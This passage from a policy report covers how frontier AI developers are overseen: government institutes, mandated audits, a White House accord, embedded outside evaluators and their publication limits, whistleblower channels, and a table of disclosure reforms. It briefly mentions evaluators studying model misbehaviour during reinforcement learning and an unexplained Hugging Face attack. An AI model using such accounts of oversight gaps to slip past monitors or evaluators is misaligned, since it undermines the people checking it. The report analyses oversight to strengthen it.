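That June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. It remained the industry's main contact for voluntary testing.

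The British institute changed mostly in emphasis, since it kept testing frontier models and studying loss of control. The change at the American institute was more visible in what it published. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly published tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but the renamed US center's best-known evaluation of 2025 covered DeepSeek's models, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. The center kept its agreements with American developers, so the government may have lost little information.

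Neither minister needed a vote to do this, and a minister who saw no use for an institute could close it about as easily. Both institutes probably survived because they could serve the new governments' interest in security.

### Audits that the law requires or organizes

When Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Mondaq. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a "high-level summary". The developer must give the full report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general only if they ask for it, so the full report could stay private if they don't.

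The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet agreed on such standards for frontier models. Schruers of the trade group CCIA said at the December debate that lawmakers first had to define what an audit would measure. He suggested using established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, Keith reported.

California has started with rules for auditors. SB 813 provides for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The November recommendations would make independent verification compulsory.

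Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government would license competing verifiers. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this approach and campaigns for it, welcomed the power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. It also wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

Competition could encourage verifiers to improve their methods, but a developer that chooses its own verifier may prefer a lenient one. The threat of losing a licence would do little to deter leniency, because catastrophes are rare and a careless verifier could go years without a visible failure.

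Some of the best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common pool and had other people recheck some readings. Auditors working under this system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

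The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment cannot show whether the pooled payment alone would have been enough. A second inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but there is often no comparable way to check an auditor's opinion that a developer's safeguards are adequate.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the voluntary, one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator checks both, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

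The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, and the companies are to develop standards among themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

The board committee may be the most useful part, because a board can overrule or dismiss a chief executive, which no outside evaluator can do. But directors answer mainly to the company's owners, and the committee does not report to the public, so if it received a damning report and did nothing, outsiders might never find out.

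### Evaluators inside the companies

Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further by promising outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). They would verify safety practices, report incidents and examine how Anthropic trains its models. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Giving evaluators access inside a developer matters because some dangers arise long before a model is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began earlier in development. Apollo, a non-profit, stood to gain work from this argument, but the incident supports it.

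Anthropic and OpenAI then tried to limit what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

Anthropic's final terms for METR were much closer to the promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly question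 a redaction.

Newer evaluators get less freedom. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, for example, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are more limited:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so.
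- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and access to a handful of models. It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-like access.
- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
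- Goodfire will examine the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

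*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. So far, the programme is a weaker version of what Altman promised. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027, so it could still be a first step.

### What outside reviewers found and could not publish

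METR's work at Anthropic, which began before the September pledge, shows how much an outside reviewer can learn from internal access. From mid-August to late October, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. It also compared the public and private versions of the August Risk Report and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

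METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have checked this themselves.

Institutions that receive disclosures still cannot check most of what they are told. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* noted that in a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had withheld little that mattered to METR's conclusions. The two exercises covered different subjects, so the contrast does not prove that Anthropic became more secretive.

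Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible. METR at least had the right to list the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much was left out.

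Evaluators can depend on a developer even if they take no fee from it. Donors fund METR, but AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they worried that a harsh process would deter developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They told readers that this concern influenced how they drafted and redacted their report, according to Reuters, but they stood by their findings.

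Accenture has more obvious ties to the company it evaluates. Anthropic pays for the evaluation, and admits that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The two companies also run a joint business group. An open letter from evaluators argued against such commercial ties (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

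Gyges also rejects METR as a check, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He is right that METR could not force Anthropic to let it back in. But expelling METR would do Anthropic some harm, since METR could announce the expulsion and people would ask what it had been about to find. Letting a fixed-term agreement expire would do less harm.

METR also has few substitutes. It says it works with the UK institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so some public bodies rely on the same small group of experts as the companies.

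### Employees as a remaining channel

If a company stops publishing, its employees still know what its tests found, and whistleblower laws let some of them tell an authority without the company's consent. Emergency agencies in California and Illinois also accept incident reports from the public.

Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but nobody can sue privately over the law's other duties. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. A court can order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees. Mondaq notes that Illinois also protects contractors, who may do much of the testing.

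Companies can still close this channel through contracts or fear. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticize it. Those who refused, including Kokotajlo, risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

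Whichever account is correct, SB 53 may not protect an employee who tells an embedded evaluator about a hidden test result, because embedded evaluators are not on the law's list of people to whom employees can safely report. Legislators could fix this by adding accredited evaluators to the list.

Whistleblowing is a poor substitute for regular reports. An employee usually comes forward once, about one problem, and often loses their career as a result. If the authority keeps the complaint confidential and doesn't act on it, the public doesn't learn about the problem.

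### Reforms that could make disclosure last

| Reform | Withdrawal it blocks | Withdrawal it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory basis | Repeal by a single official | Non-enforcement and exemptions | Useless duties are hard to remove |
| Several recipients | Non-enforcement by one agency | Dilution, if all receive the same weak document | Duplicate work and more risk of leaks |
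| Independent funding | Non-enforcement through budget cuts, and dilution by auditors afraid of losing a client | Silence, if the company refuses access | A levy, and dependence on whoever sets it |
| Publication by default | Silence and heavier redaction | Dilution, if companies write less down | Less candour and some security risk |
| Fixed review dates | Dilution as rules become outdated | Repeal at the review | Repeated lobbying |
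| Standard formats | Dilution through omitted or changed tests | Delay and non-enforcement | Companies keep running outdated tests |

A statute could give the US center a fixed mission and require it to publish its evaluations. A commerce secretary could not then change the mission or the publication requirement alone. The statute would not guarantee the center funding or an inquisitive director.

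A federal law that overrode the state duties could leave one American recipient instead of three. But with several recipients, each may assume another is reading the reports. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring every recipient to publish how many reports it received and what it did about them.

Independent funding is the most direct remedy for the capture of auditors. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors and set their fees, much as in Gujarat. But a legislature could still abolish that body. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created a board to oversee company auditors, funded by fees from listed companies and brokers. In 2025 the House voted to abolish it, though the provision failed in the Senate.

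Publication by default would make the developer justify each redaction, so disclosure of the full text would not depend on an official thinking to ask for it. Illinois could apply this to its audit reports. For commercial secrets that lose their value within a couple of years, a law could allow delayed publication but set the date in advance. The biggest drawback is that auditors may write less bluntly if future plaintiffs can read their reports than if they are writing for a regulator.

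A standard format is probably the easiest of these reforms to adopt. Companies could be required to fill in a form that lists each type of danger, marking each one "tested", "not tested" or "tested but withheld". A developer that withheld a bad result would then have to make a false statement to pass as one that had run no test. Evaluators have started something similar for their own work, and Transluce will use a published standard to document the conditions OpenAI set. Companies might still choose easy tests, so someone would have to update the form.

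Fixed review dates provide an occasion for that, and for ending duties that are no longer useful. In 1995 Congress passed a law under which many of the regular reports it required from federal agencies would end after four years, and it later kept some that it still wanted. This method removes reports that nobody reads, but it could also end reports on rare catastrophes, which can look useless for years before anyone needs them. A legislature could instead keep each AI disclosure duty in force unless it voted to remove it, and have the reviewers publish who had used the reports and for what.
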